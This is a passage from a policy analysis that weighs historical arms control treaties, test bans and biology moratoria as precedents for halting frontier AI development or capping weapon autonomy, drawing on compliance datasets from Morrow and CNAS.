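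Ukraine could not leave the same way, because members must give six months' notice and a country at war stays bound until the war ends. It has instead declared the treaty "suspended", which Landmine Monitor considers unlawful. There are signs that Ukrainian forces have used mines. Landmine Monitor also noted that the United States sent Ukraine anti-personnel mines in 2024, breaking a 32-year moratorium on exports. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest figure since 2020.

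Armies broke the conditional rule minefield by minefield, and it was seldom clear when they had violated it. The five governments that left the total ban did so openly, with parliamentary votes and months of warning. They also could not quickly return to using mines, which is an advantage of possession bans even when they end. Finland and Poland had each destroyed about a million mines and had to start acquiring them again.

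#### A treaty that already limits autonomy

The Mine Ban Treaty is relevant to autonomy because it defines an anti-personnel mine as one set off by the presence, proximity or contact of a person. The treaty allows the same charge if a soldier watches the road and sets it off by wire. In effect, members agreed that a human must decide on each explosion, and they enforced this by getting rid of mines that explode without that decision.

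The ban on anti-personnel mines is probably the best treaty precedent for an autonomy cap, because armies gave up working weapons that they had used for decades. It is still an imperfect one, because campaigners objected mainly to mines that maimed farmers years after a war, and few of them were thinking about machine decisions. The treaty also still allows anti-vehicle mines, which explode without anyone's approval too but which armies valued more. Five countries later left the treaty as they came to fear an invasion.

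The Convention on Cluster Munitions, by contrast, permits some weapons partly because they can find their own targets. A cluster munition scatters small bombs over a wide area, and for many common types between 5% and 15% of them fail to explode and remain dangerous. The convention bans these weapons but exempts those with fewer than ten submunitions if each one weighs more than 4 kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and will destroy or deactivate itself. CNAS says Australia ensured that the final text allowed an artillery shell that releases two anti-tank submunitions. Negotiators accepted the added autonomy because they expected it to spare civilians.

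As of 2022, no member of the Convention on Cluster Munitions had used the weapons since joining. But Russia, Ukraine and the United States are not members, and both Russian and Ukrainian forces have used cluster munitions in Ukraine. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the convention.

### Two missile treaties that outsiders helped to end

The INF Treaty was the most thorough possession ban the superpowers ever agreed to. They destroyed 2,692 missiles under inspection within three years of its taking effect. The right to inspect ended in 2001. According to CNAS, Russia began complaining in 2007 that the treaty did not restrict China. Reports of banned Russian missile tests emerged in 2012. The United States formally accused Russia of violating the treaty in 2014 and left it in August 2019.

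Sixteen days later the US military fired a ground-launched cruise missile beyond the old 500-kilometre limit. The military could do this so quickly because the treaty had covered only land-launched missiles. The navy had kept similar missiles at sea, and the test used a version of a naval missile in a naval launcher. A possession ban slows a country's return to a weapon only if the country also gives up the skills and parts needed to build it. Even so, the treaty kept a class of missiles out of Europe for most of its 31 years.

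New START limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on up to 700 missiles and bombers, and let each inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. The inspections stopped during the Covid pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would respect the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries with no agreed ceiling on such weapons for the first time in decades, according to Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*. They mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

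Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, attributes the failure to replace it mainly to the war in Ukraine and American worries about China's growing arsenal. Moscow offered to keep the main limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). By September the Kremlin was saying that talks should have started "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026). When the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen in November, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

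The United States and Russia can both build up again without making new weapons, because they have spare warheads in storage and room for them on existing missiles. In *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Russia's envoy in Geneva said Washington had let the treaty lapse because it was ready to use its "breakaway" capability, which probably means its stored warheads.

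A third country's weapons helped end both treaties. Two rivals can agree on a limit more easily than twenty countries can, but their agreement depends on both being able to ignore other countries. An agreement between the United States and China to halt AI development or cap AI autonomy would have the same weakness if a third country came close to catching up.

### Why total bans have done better in war

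Lamberth and Scharre find that total bans hold better in wartime than conditional rules. They base this on cases such as gas, exploding bullets and blinding lasers, where bans mostly held, and submarines and bombing, where conditional rules collapsed in the Second World War. CNAS's list of historical attempts at arms control labels three agreements as regulating use, and counts those on submarines and mines as failures and the one on incendiary weapons as a mixed success.

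This is partly because a breach of a total ban is easy to recognize. Any use of gas breaks a ban on using it, but when a bomb lands on a city, the pilot may have been aiming at a railway, and the two sides will disagree about it. Enemies were also unlikely to agree on how to interpret the 1923 draft rules for air warfare, which would have allowed bombing near the front if there was a "reasonable presumption" that the target was important enough to justify the danger to civilians.

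Leaders can also control a weapon more easily when its use is forbidden than when rules only limit how it is used. Governments in the Second World War kept their gas in depots under central control. Bombers and submarines were out fighting every day, so hundreds of pilots and captains had to apply the rules themselves, often at night and in danger.

Complicated rules can work in peacetime. The INF Treaty and New START ran to many pages of definitions, but they covered only two countries and limited what those countries could own, rather than what an officer could do under the stress of battle. The bans on mines and cluster munitions open with a simple promise and put the exceptions in the definitions.

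A serious problem with the finding is that states choose what to ban. At The Hague in 1899 Russia proposed a total ban on submarines in naval battles, and Britain tried again in 1921. Both attempts failed because other navies wanted submarines. States settled for conditional rules, which later collapsed, because the weapon was too useful to give up. By contrast, CNAS says that by 1939 governments knew gas would do little to change the outcome of a battle. Total bans may look strong partly because states agree to them only when they can do without the weapon.

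Simple rules also failed in some cases. The 1899 ban on gas shells was fairly clear, but it failed within a year of the outbreak of the First World War. A ban on dropping explosives from balloons was clearer still, but Germany bombed Liège from an airship in the first month of the war. Comparing the two landmine rules suggests that a total ban does help, but most of the countries that joined the ban found it easy to keep. A clear line seems to make restraint more likely when a weapon is of middling value, but to make little difference when a country believes its survival could depend on the weapon.

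### Which kind of rule an autonomy cap would be

The rule that no machine launches nuclear weapons looks like an absolute ban. It has no exceptions, only nine countries have such weapons, and their leaders control them closely. Perry World House observes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow machine launch, though they have not formally committed to renouncing it. In November The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a report that the three powers were discussing a mutual commitment to restrict AI in their arsenals. The same governments could not agree even to start talks on the number of warheads. Supporters of caps can reasonably point to this contrast, although the objection to the Biden–Xi agreement, that it required neither side to give anything up, applies here too.

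Soldiers notice a gas attack at once, but a breach of a nuclear cap could stay as well hidden as Perimeter did. In that respect, the cap resembles the Biological Weapons Convention more than the Geneva Protocol.

A rule that a human must approve each strike is conditional, and it has most of the features that made earlier conditional rules fail. The drones it would cover are cheap and lawful, and thousands of soldiers carry them. A strike's legality would depend on whether someone had pressed a button, and the wreckage would look the same either way. A soldier could break the rule by accident, for instance by launching a drone in the wrong mode. The rule would also handicap forces most when the fighting was hardest. The old law required submarines to surface before sinking a merchant ship, and so to give up their one advantage. Similarly, a drone that has to wait for approval is useless when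 the enemy has jammed its radio link.

Negotiators could try to make the conditional rule absolute, as they did with mines, for example by banning any weapon that can attack people without a command, whatever its user intends. Such a ban would be harder to verify, because a mine's trigger is a physical part that an inspector can look for, while a drone's autonomy is only software. It would also need the support of the countries most likely to fight a major war, which are the ones that stayed out of the mine treaty or left it.

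### Whether fear of retaliation can hold a cap in place

Supporters of caps can reasonably dispute the argument that only possession bans are safe. They argue that gas stockpiles protected the ban on using gas during the Second World War, because each government knew that its own soldiers and cities would be gassed in return if it used gas.

The two-state game from the theory section shows how this could work. With r at 1 and g at 4, if its rival takes a year to respond to a breach, a state keeps its promise when it values next year at least 60% as much as this year. If the rival can respond in three months, the threshold drops to about 13%, so even a very impatient state would keep its promise. If the rival has destroyed its weapons and needs three years to rebuild them, the threshold rises to 84%. A state that gives up its stockpile therefore needs inspectors to catch cheating early, while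 one that keeps it can rely more on its own ability to retaliate.

An autonomy cap may be less fragile than a halt, partly because each side can still respond in kind if the other breaks the cap. An air force that found its rival's drones choosing their own targets could load similar software within days if it had prepared any.

Retaliation can deter a breach only if the breach is noticed, which is hard for the reasons already given, and if the retaliation would hurt. Gas reprisals would have hit crowded cities, which leaders on both sides dreaded. A threat to automate nuclear launch in return would be weak, because a government with safe submarines would gain little by carrying it out. A threat to retaliate on the battlefield would be more believable, but the line between permitted and banned autonomy is much less clear there.

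CNAS argues instead that armies might have found restraint easier in both world wars if they had not owned the weapons when the fighting started, and that the later possession bans were right to remove them. But Germany had no large stock of chlorine weapons in 1914 and needed only months to prepare the attack at Ypres, so lacking a stockpile mainly delays a determined country rather than stopping it.

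The threat of retaliation also protects only those who can retaliate. Most wars since 1945 have been between unequal sides, and a state that let its drones choose targets among an insurgent group would have as little reason to fear retaliation in kind as Italy had when it used poison gas in Ethiopia.

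## Case histories: attempts to stop a technology from being developed

Most of the treaties above dealt with weapons that armies already had. A capability halt has to work earlier, while people are still developing or improving the technology. Governments and scientists have tried this with nuclear weapons, missile defences and several kinds of biology. They rarely tried to stop all work on a technology, and more often stopped one step that the work depended on, such as setting off a test explosion, awarding a grant or starting a pregnancy.

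### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan to rid the world of nuclear weapons. At the time only the United States had any, about nine in total. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage the uranium mines, the enrichment plants and every reactor that could make bomb material. The plan's designers thought inspectors could never keep up with rival national programmes, because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. If only the authority could lawfully run such a plant, finding anyone else running one would prove a violation.

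The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on who should give something up first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would open its territory and stop its own programme, and the United States would dispose of its bombs once the controls were working. The plan also barred any country from vetoing the punishment of a violator. The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed that all countries first outlaw the bomb and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss controls. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition kept it from taking effect. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

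The Baruch Plan did not stop the development of nuclear weapons, and historians still argue about whether the American and Soviet governments meant their offers. It failed even though only those two countries really mattered and the Soviet Union had no bomb yet. Its failure is weaker evidence against a simple pause, because the plan would also have put an entire industry under international ownership. But any halt favours whoever is ahead when it starts. Under the plan, American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb after the United States gave up its own, while Soviet scientists would have had to stop before they learned.

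### Nuclear test bans

Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, without a treaty or inspectors, while they negotiated a ban. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 and, two months later, set off the largest bomb in history. Soviet scientists must have been preparing during the pause. The United States had prepared less and did not begin its next big series of atmospheric tests until April 1962.

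The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. It left out underground tests partly because the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and the Soviets would accept no more than three. Countries downwind could detect fallout from atmospheric tests, so that part of the ban needed no inspectors. The treaty did little to limit capability. *30 years later* (2026), by IPPNW, an international federation of doctors against nuclear war, notes that the nuclear powers went on developing new weapons underground. The United States carried out most of its tests after signing. France and China never joined, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

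The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, including underground ones. It is still not in force because nine of the 44 named countries that must ratify it, including the United States, Russia and China, have not done so. Kommersant put the number of ratifications at 179 in September 2026. Yet the main nuclear powers have behaved much as if the treaty were in force. The last confirmed Soviet test was in 1990, the last British one in 1991, the last American one in 1992, and the last French and Chinese ones in 1996. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested between 2006 and 2017.

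The end of nuclear testing held some of these countries back more than others. Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) counts more than 2,000 explosions before the treaty, over half of them American. China stopped after 45, so it had far less data for checking new designs by computer. Experts told Losey (*Experts*, 2025) that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and have a chance to catch up. The ban therefore favors the leading country, as the Baruch Plan did, but China still accepted it.

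The halt in nuclear testing is less certain to last than it was a few years ago. In late 2025 President Trump ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) note in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that he gave the order to a department that does not test nuclear weapons, and that his officials did not make clear whether he meant explosions. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that Russia also threatened to resume testing. The United States accuses China of setting off a nuclear explosion in June 2020 equivalent to 10 tons of TNT, about one fifteen-hundredth of the Hiroshima bomb. China denies it, and the seismic data are inconclusive.

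Monitoring is weakest for explosions that small. The treaty's sensors work better than its negotiators expected, but short-notice inspections can begin only once the treaty is in force. A country could also muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment to learn how to detect such tests. In October the US mission to the UN called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty", according to Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). That claim seems too strong. If a state has cheated with explosions of a few tons, it has still gone without the much larger tests it would want for a new high-yield warhead.

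The test ban meets the five tests of a firm precedent better than the rule that a person must launch nuclear weapons does. The main nuclear powers adopted it in practice, they have kept to it for thirty years as far as anyone can prove, and at least China gave up something useful. Outsiders can also detect any large breach. Like a halt to AI capability growth, the ban froze development and let everyone keep what they already had. It differs most from an AI halt in what the participants gave up, because a somewhat better warhead adds little for a country that can already destroy its enemies, while a better AI model can be worth billions to the company that sells it.

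### Missile defence from 1972 to 2002

A country whose missile defences could block nuclear retaliation might be tempted to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to get through. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to defend only two sites each, later reduced to one. They also agreed not to develop or test defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Laboratory research stayed legal because satellites could not detect it.

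The Soviet Union kept its interceptors around Moscow, and the United States shut its only site in 1976 after a few months of operation. Neither country gave up a defence that would have worked well, because an attacker could add warheads more cheaply than a defender could add interceptors. The temptation to build defences grew after 1983, when Ronald Reagan announced a plan to put them in space. His administration reinterpreted the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to permit more testing, but Congress refused to fund tests that the older interpretation prohibited. Maas credits treaty commitments and worries about risk with keeping the United States from pursuing several space-based projects, including a laser powered by a nuclear explosion (Verfassungsblog).

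Detection also helped enforce the treaty. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government at first called it a space-tracking station, but admitted the violation in 1989 and then took the radar down.

In December 2001 George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would leave the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, citing the danger of missiles from countries such as North Korea. By then interceptors had improved and the Soviet Union no longer existed. The United States now has 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, and in 2025 Trump ordered work on interceptors in space. The halt lasted thirty years, a long time in weapons development, but it ended once the United States thought it would gain more by building interceptors.

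### Two pauses in biology that ended in rules

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, or put genes from animal viruses into them. Nobody could enforce the pause, but the field was small and mostly publicly funded, and no one is known to have broken it.

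The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975, scientists meeting at Asilomar, California, agreed to continue under strict guidelines, which influenced the later rules of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025). Self-restraint became harder once there was a prize to compete for. The biotechnology company Genentech opened in 1976, and a year later a university team racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified.

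In October 2014, after accidents at government laboratories, the White House paused new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals. The pause halted 21 projects, though the NIH later made exceptions for ten. Officials could detect violations through grant records, but they could only ask privately funded laboratories to stop. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and began reviewing such proposals case by case.

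The dispute returned after the Covid pandemic. In May 2025 Trump ordered agencies to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the White House wrote a new policy, and to end funding for such research in countries like China. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal grants for up to five years. Officials missed the order's 120-day deadline for writing the policy. Two former government advisers write in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* that informed people on both sides often could not agree because the dispute was about values. That helps explain why the government has stopped and restarted this research without settling the dispute.

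### Cloned and edited children

Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell, in February 1997. Most countries soon banned human reproductive cloning, and nearly thirty years later there is no confirmed case of a cloned child. Clinics would not need much special equipment to clone a person, and nobody inspects them for cloning, so a secret clone would probably be discovered only if someone involved talked. The philosopher Anders Sandberg thinks the ban has worked simply because hardly anyone wants to clone people (Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*). Couples who cannot conceive have other options. Animal cloning, which does have customers, has continued.

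Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants can inherit. UNESCO's bioethics committee opposed such changes in 2015, as UN News (2015) reported, and about 70 countries prohibit them. In November 2018 a journalist found the registration of a Chinese trial online, and the scientist behind it, He Jiankui, then announced that he had already helped produce twin girls with edited genes. A court sentenced him to three years in prison. One scientist with a small team had broken a norm that almost the whole field supported, only six years after scientists developed the main editing tool, though others did not quickly follow him.

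Families gave up little by going without embryo editing, because doctors can already screen embryos for most of the inherited diseases it might prevent. Companies that edit patients' genes in ways their children don't inherit also have a reason to avoid a scandal. In 2025 their trade group and two scientific societies issued the *Call for a 10-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing*. But American start-ups began raising money to study embryo editing that same year. If they find paying customers, the halt will face real commercial pressure for the first time.

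### Mirror bacteria

All known organisms build their DNA from right-handed parts and their proteins from left-handed ones. Chemists can make mirror-image versions of these parts, and in principle someone could build a whole bacterium from them. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) warned that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. It could then spread through people, animals and crops with little to stop it. Some of the 38 scientists who signed the paper had hoped to create a mirror bacterium themselves.

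The scientists proposed a narrow ban on trying to build a mirror organism, or making a full set of mirror genes or proteins from which someone else could build one. Under their proposal, work would continue on individual mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs. They could propose this because chemists can make the useful molecules without a mirror bacterium. Rigouts and Becker (2026), in *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria*, see more promise in the organisms, including new platforms for bioengineering, but WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) lists few foreseeable benefits.

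The call has already changed behaviour. As recently as 2019, the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a project to build mirror cells. According to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), such projects have shrunk or ended, and several American funders now refuse to support them. But there is still no formal moratorium, and biologists disagree about whether to allow the creation of a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins. A mirror ribosome would make drug production easier but would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell.

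Holding back from mirror life has meant giving up very little so far, because the organism is probably 10 to 30 years away (Glickstein 2026, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*). In the two-state game, g looks tiny and r enormous, so a state should refrain whatever its rivals do. Accordingly, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, want the United States to promise never to build mirror life, even if it suspects another country of trying. They worry about people who misjudge the payoffs, for instance by thinking that the danger is exaggerated or that they could control the organism as a weapon. They also expect few reliable warning signs before somebody succeeds.

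### What the lasting stops have in common

The table compares these cases with frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. It leaves out the Baruch Plan, which never took effect.

| What stopped | For how long | Commercial value | Who could do it | Would outsiders notice? | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test explosions | 30 years so far | Almost none | A few states | Yes, unless very small | Governments |
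| Most missile defences | 30 years | Almost none | Two states | Yes, once testing began | Governments |
| Human cloning | Nearly 30 years so far | Low | Many clinics, in principle | Only if someone talked | Private |
| Heritable gene editing | Since its invention, with one known breach | Uncertain, perhaps high | Many laboratories | Only if someone talked | Public and private |
| Mirror bacteria | About two years so far | Low | Nobody yet | Probably not | Mostly public and charitable |
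| Some recombinant DNA work | 7 months | Very high later | Dozens of laboratories | Mostly through colleagues | Mostly public |
| Some virus research | 3 years, then again from 2025 | Low | Dozens of laboratories | Yes, in grant records | Mostly public |
| *Frontier AI* | *No halt yet* | *Very high already* | *A few companies* | *Partly* | *Private* |

Low commercial value is the most common feature of the stops that lasted, but it isn't enough by itself. Virus research earns little, yet its pause ended because many scientists and officials thought the work would help protect people from pandemics. The stop on cloning has lasted even though cloning is hard to detect and many clinics could do it, apparently because so few people want it. Nuclear testing was valuable to armed forces, but only a few states could do it and they could watch one another. So it seems a stop can last if either almost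 nobody wants the technology or the few who can build it can see what the others are doing. Sandberg's survey of technology bans reaches a similar conclusion, and also finds that bans work better when one body makes and enforces the decision.

Frontier AI plainly fails the test of demand, because companies already sell it. In biology, by contrast, restraint mostly came before there was an industry to object.

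The best argument that a halt could work is that few companies can build advanced AI. Scarce chips limit their number, much as scarce plutonium limits who can build nuclear bombs, but better algorithms are steadily weakening the limit on AI. Two governments could regulate most of today's leading companies, but perhaps not most of the leading companies in ten years.

Training an AI model is harder to detect than a nuclear test, which seismometers on other continents can pick up, but easier to detect than cloning an embryo. A large data centre is hard to hide, but it looks much the same from outside whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

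Governments cannot stop AI by withdrawing grants, because private investors pay for most of it. American research on embryonic stem cells suggests what would happen if they tried. In 1996 Congress banned federal funding for research that destroys human embryos, and private donors and several states paid for it instead. A government could still control AI's chips or electricity, but it would have to confront an industry, whereas the NIH only had to withhold grants.

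Mirror life may be a more useful model than the older cases because its opponents want to forbid one dangerous end product while allowing the useful research around it. An AI halt could similarly forbid systems that improve themselves without people, while allowing medical or translation software. This would require a line that engineers could recognise before crossing it, and substitutes good enough to satisfy most customers. Biologists are already struggling to agree on whether research should stop short of a mirror ribosome. The drugs that mirror life might produce can be made in other ways, but general-purpose AI has no obvious substitute.

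### The argument that someone will always build it

Many people who oppose a halt think it would be futile. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated this idea carefully in his technology completion conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Sandberg explains that this is plausible because most things get easier to do over time, and a large population always includes a few people who want what everyone else rejects.

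Progress in neighbouring fields also makes a technology harder to stop. The synthetic biologist Sebastian Oehm told The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes* that the default path of technology leads towards mirror life even if nobody aims for it, because researchers develop the necessary tools for other reasons. Similarly, chips made for video games turned out to be good for training AI models.

Several of these cases support the conjecture. The Soviet Union built an atomic bomb, recombinant DNA became an industry, the United States built its missile defences, and He Jiankui edited embryos. In each case somebody wanted the technology, and it arrived between a few months and thirty years after the attempt to stop it. The conjecture covers only important capabilities, and human cloning may not be one, so it isn't a clear counterexample. Mirror bacteria can't yet contradict the conjecture, because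 nobody knows how to make them.

The best counterexamples are technologies that were useful and within reach. Maas notes that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had considered or begun. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan could probably have finished theirs. They stopped for reasons that included American pressure and protection, and they have gone without the bomb for decades. American regulators also approved no new construction of commercial nuclear reactors between 1978 and 2012, although nobody had banned it. But these halts were national, and both technologies survived because other countries already had the bomb or kept building reactors.

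No case can refute the conjecture outright, because it sets no deadline. Even if nobody clones a person for three hundred years, someone might the year after. The conjecture is also a weak objection to a halt, because supporters of a halt mostly want time to make AI safe and do not expect to prevent it forever. For their purposes, what matters is how long a stop can last. Stops on things that powerful organisations wanted have lasted from a few months to about thirty years. Even a few months could matter in a field that moves as fast as AI, but seven months of restraint among a few dozen academic biologists is little evidence of how companies with investors to satisfy would behave.

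The conjecture also gives no reason to prefer an autonomy cap. If someone eventually builds whatever is useful, someone should also eventually let machines make whatever decisions it is useful to delegate, and delegating usually takes less money and equipment than building a more capable system. A cap also has to hold for as long as the capable machines exist, while a halt can succeed by lasting until researchers know how to control the next generation of systems.

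## Datasets: what counts across many cases show

Most of the cases discussed so far are famous, and famous cases may not be typical. Four research projects have each collected many cases. One grades how well states obeyed the laws of war, one lists attempts at arms control, and two collect technologies that people could have pursued but didn't. If limits on delegation hold better than limits on capability, the difference might show up in their overall results.

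### How well states obeyed the laws of war

Morrow and Jo (2006), in *Compliance with the Laws of War*, built a dataset on twentieth-century wars between states. Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, used it to study every such war from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. Each case records what one country did to one enemy on one issue in one war. France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War is one case, and Germany's treatment of French prisoners is another.

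The nine issues are aerial bombing, ceasefires, chemical and biological weapons, civilians, cultural property, conduct at sea, prisoners of war, the wounded and declarations of war. Researchers read histories and news reports, then scored how serious and how frequent a country's violations were. They also noted who was responsible, how clearly the acts broke a treaty and how good the evidence was. Morrow combined seriousness and frequency into four levels of compliance. He found full compliance in 41% of 947 cases and high compliance, with only minor or infrequent violations, in another 32%. Compliance was low in 21%, and in the remaining 6% the country largely ignored the rule.

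Morrow then ranked the issues by average compliance, leaving out declarations of war because an enemy cannot answer a violation in kind.

| Rank | Issue | Who can easily break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical and biological weapons | Only commanders who issue the weapons |
| 2 | Ceasefires | Local commanders |
| 3 | Conduct at sea | Ship captains |
| 4 | Aerial bombing | Pilots |
| 5 | Cultural property | Any soldier |
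| 6 | The wounded | Any soldier |
| 7 | Prisoners of war | Any soldier |
| 8 | Civilians | Any soldier |

He explains the ranking by how easily individuals can break each rule. A soldier can't use gas unless someone hands it out, but anyone with a rifle can shoot a prisoner. When individuals break a rule, the enemy can't tell whether their government ordered it, and retaliation can start a feud that neither government wanted. The gap between the top and bottom of the ranking is about one level of compliance, as large as any effect in the study.

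This is another reason to expect a rule about nuclear launch to hold better than one about drones. But the people who design a cap can give individual soldiers less opportunity to break it, for instance by fitting drones with coded locks like those on American nuclear weapons.

Surprisingly, conduct at sea ranks third and bombing fourth, even though the limits on submarines and bombing collapsed in the Second World War. One reason is probably that the averages do not weight campaigns by how destructive they were, so a minor belligerent that never bombed a city counts as much as the United States bombing Japan. The researchers also assumed that a side had behaved properly at sea when they lacked evidence about its conduct there.

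### Reciprocity and ratification

Enemies tended to behave about equally well or badly. In 290 of 533 pairs, the two sides had the same level of compliance, and in only 38 did they differ by more than one level. The link remained when Morrow adjusted for the intensity of the fighting, which could by itself make both sides behave alike, and for each side's influence on the other. The match was loose, and he warns against thinking of it as tit for tat.

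Reciprocity was stronger when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty. On the four issues at the top of the table, both sides complied fully in 57% of pairs where both had ratified and 37% where neither had. A treaty may help by making clear to each side what counts as a violation. But the governments that ratified may also have been the ones that already meant to comply. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom raised this objection to clean compliance records in general.

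In German prison camps during the Second World War, for example, about 4% of western prisoners died, compared with 57% of Soviet prisoners, according to Chilton's *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's later book. Germany and the western powers had ratified the treaties on prisoners, but the Soviet Union had not. Nazi racial ideology is an obvious alternative explanation, although Morrow finds reciprocity more convincing than culture across the two world wars.

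In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, Morrow (2007) finds that democracies that had ratified a treaty showed some restraint whatever the enemy did, and interprets their ratification as a signal that they intended to comply. Democracies that had not ratified had the worst record, partly because democracies carried out most of the big bombing campaigns and no treaty on aerial bombing ever came into force. For other governments, ratifying made little difference unless the enemy had ratified too.

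This evidence suggests that if China signed an autonomy cap with the United States, it would be restrained mainly by the threat of American retaliation. That threat is weak when breaches are so hard to detect.

Morrow also found that countries were most likely to commit their first violation early in a war, contrary to the common idea that losing states break the rules in desperation. A cap might therefore be most at risk in the opening days, when surprise is most valuable. He found little sign that countries answered a violation on one issue with violations on another. If so, a rival's violation of a cap on drones would not necessarily end a cap on nuclear launch.

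Morrow's data cannot show whether caps have better precedents than halts, because every rule in the dataset concerns conduct in war. A country that secretly stockpiled anthrax in peacetime and never used it would get a perfect score. Researchers can use the data to compare rules on use with one another, but not with bans on possession or development, because the dataset includes none.

It may also be a poor guide to future wars. Chilton points out that nearly every country has now ratified the main treaties, so joint ratification no longer distinguishes one pair of enemies from another. Chilton also notes that most recent wars have been within countries. A dataset limited to wars between states would miss the Syrian government's gas attacks on its own people, which the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Erosion of the Norm of Using Chemical Weapons* (2025) describes among other recent violations.

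### Forty-four attempts at arms control

CNAS covers a wider range of limits. It lists 44 attempts at arms control, from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to New START, and judges whether each one restrained states. This reference, not CNAS, grouped them in the table by what each limit restricts. "Development" covers attempts to stop states from testing or fielding a new kind of weapon, or from acquiring one that others already had. "Possession" includes limits on how many weapons a state may have and where it may station them.

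| Where the limit applies | Held | Held partly or for a time | Failed | Unknown | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Neutron bombs (held), missile defences (for a time) |
| Possession | 11 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Japan's 250-year curb on making firearms (held), abolishing submarines (failed) |
| Use | 9 | 2 | 5 | 3 | Expanding bullets in battle (held), the medieval Church's ban on crossbows (failed) |
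| Delegation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

Among attempts with known outcomes, limits on development held in 6 of 9, limits on possession in 11 of 16, and limits on use in 9 of 16. Limits on use, which most resemble a cap on AI autonomy, held least often. But they had only two fewer successes in sixteen than limits on possession, a difference that could easily be chance even if the cases were a fair sample.

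The totals also depend heavily on how the cases are sorted, and two defensible changes would cut the success rate for possession limits from 69% to 33%. The first is to exclude four successes that are bans on stationing weapons in Antarctica, in orbit, on the moon or on the seabed. CNAS says such bans succeeded only where putting weapons there had little military value. Excluding them leaves 7 successes in 12 cases. The second is to update the table, which CNAS compiled in 2022, before New START expired and several countries left the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. Moving those three cases to "for a time" would leave 4 successes in 12.

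The development figures make the precedent for a halt look stronger than it is. Five of the nine attempts tried to keep weapons or technology away from countries that lacked them, as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty does. The other four, which limited nuclear tests, missile defences, anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs, restrained the countries that were ahead, as a halt to frontier AI would have to. CNAS counts three of these four as successes, though it considers the restraint on anti-satellite weapons under threat. That is a respectable record, but the sample is tiny and none of these weapons had buyers outside governments.

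No case in the CNAS table is mainly about delegation to machines. The closest is the 1997 landmine ban, because it outlaws a weapon that its victim sets off. Moving that case to the last row would give limits on delegation a success rate of 100%, based on one treaty.

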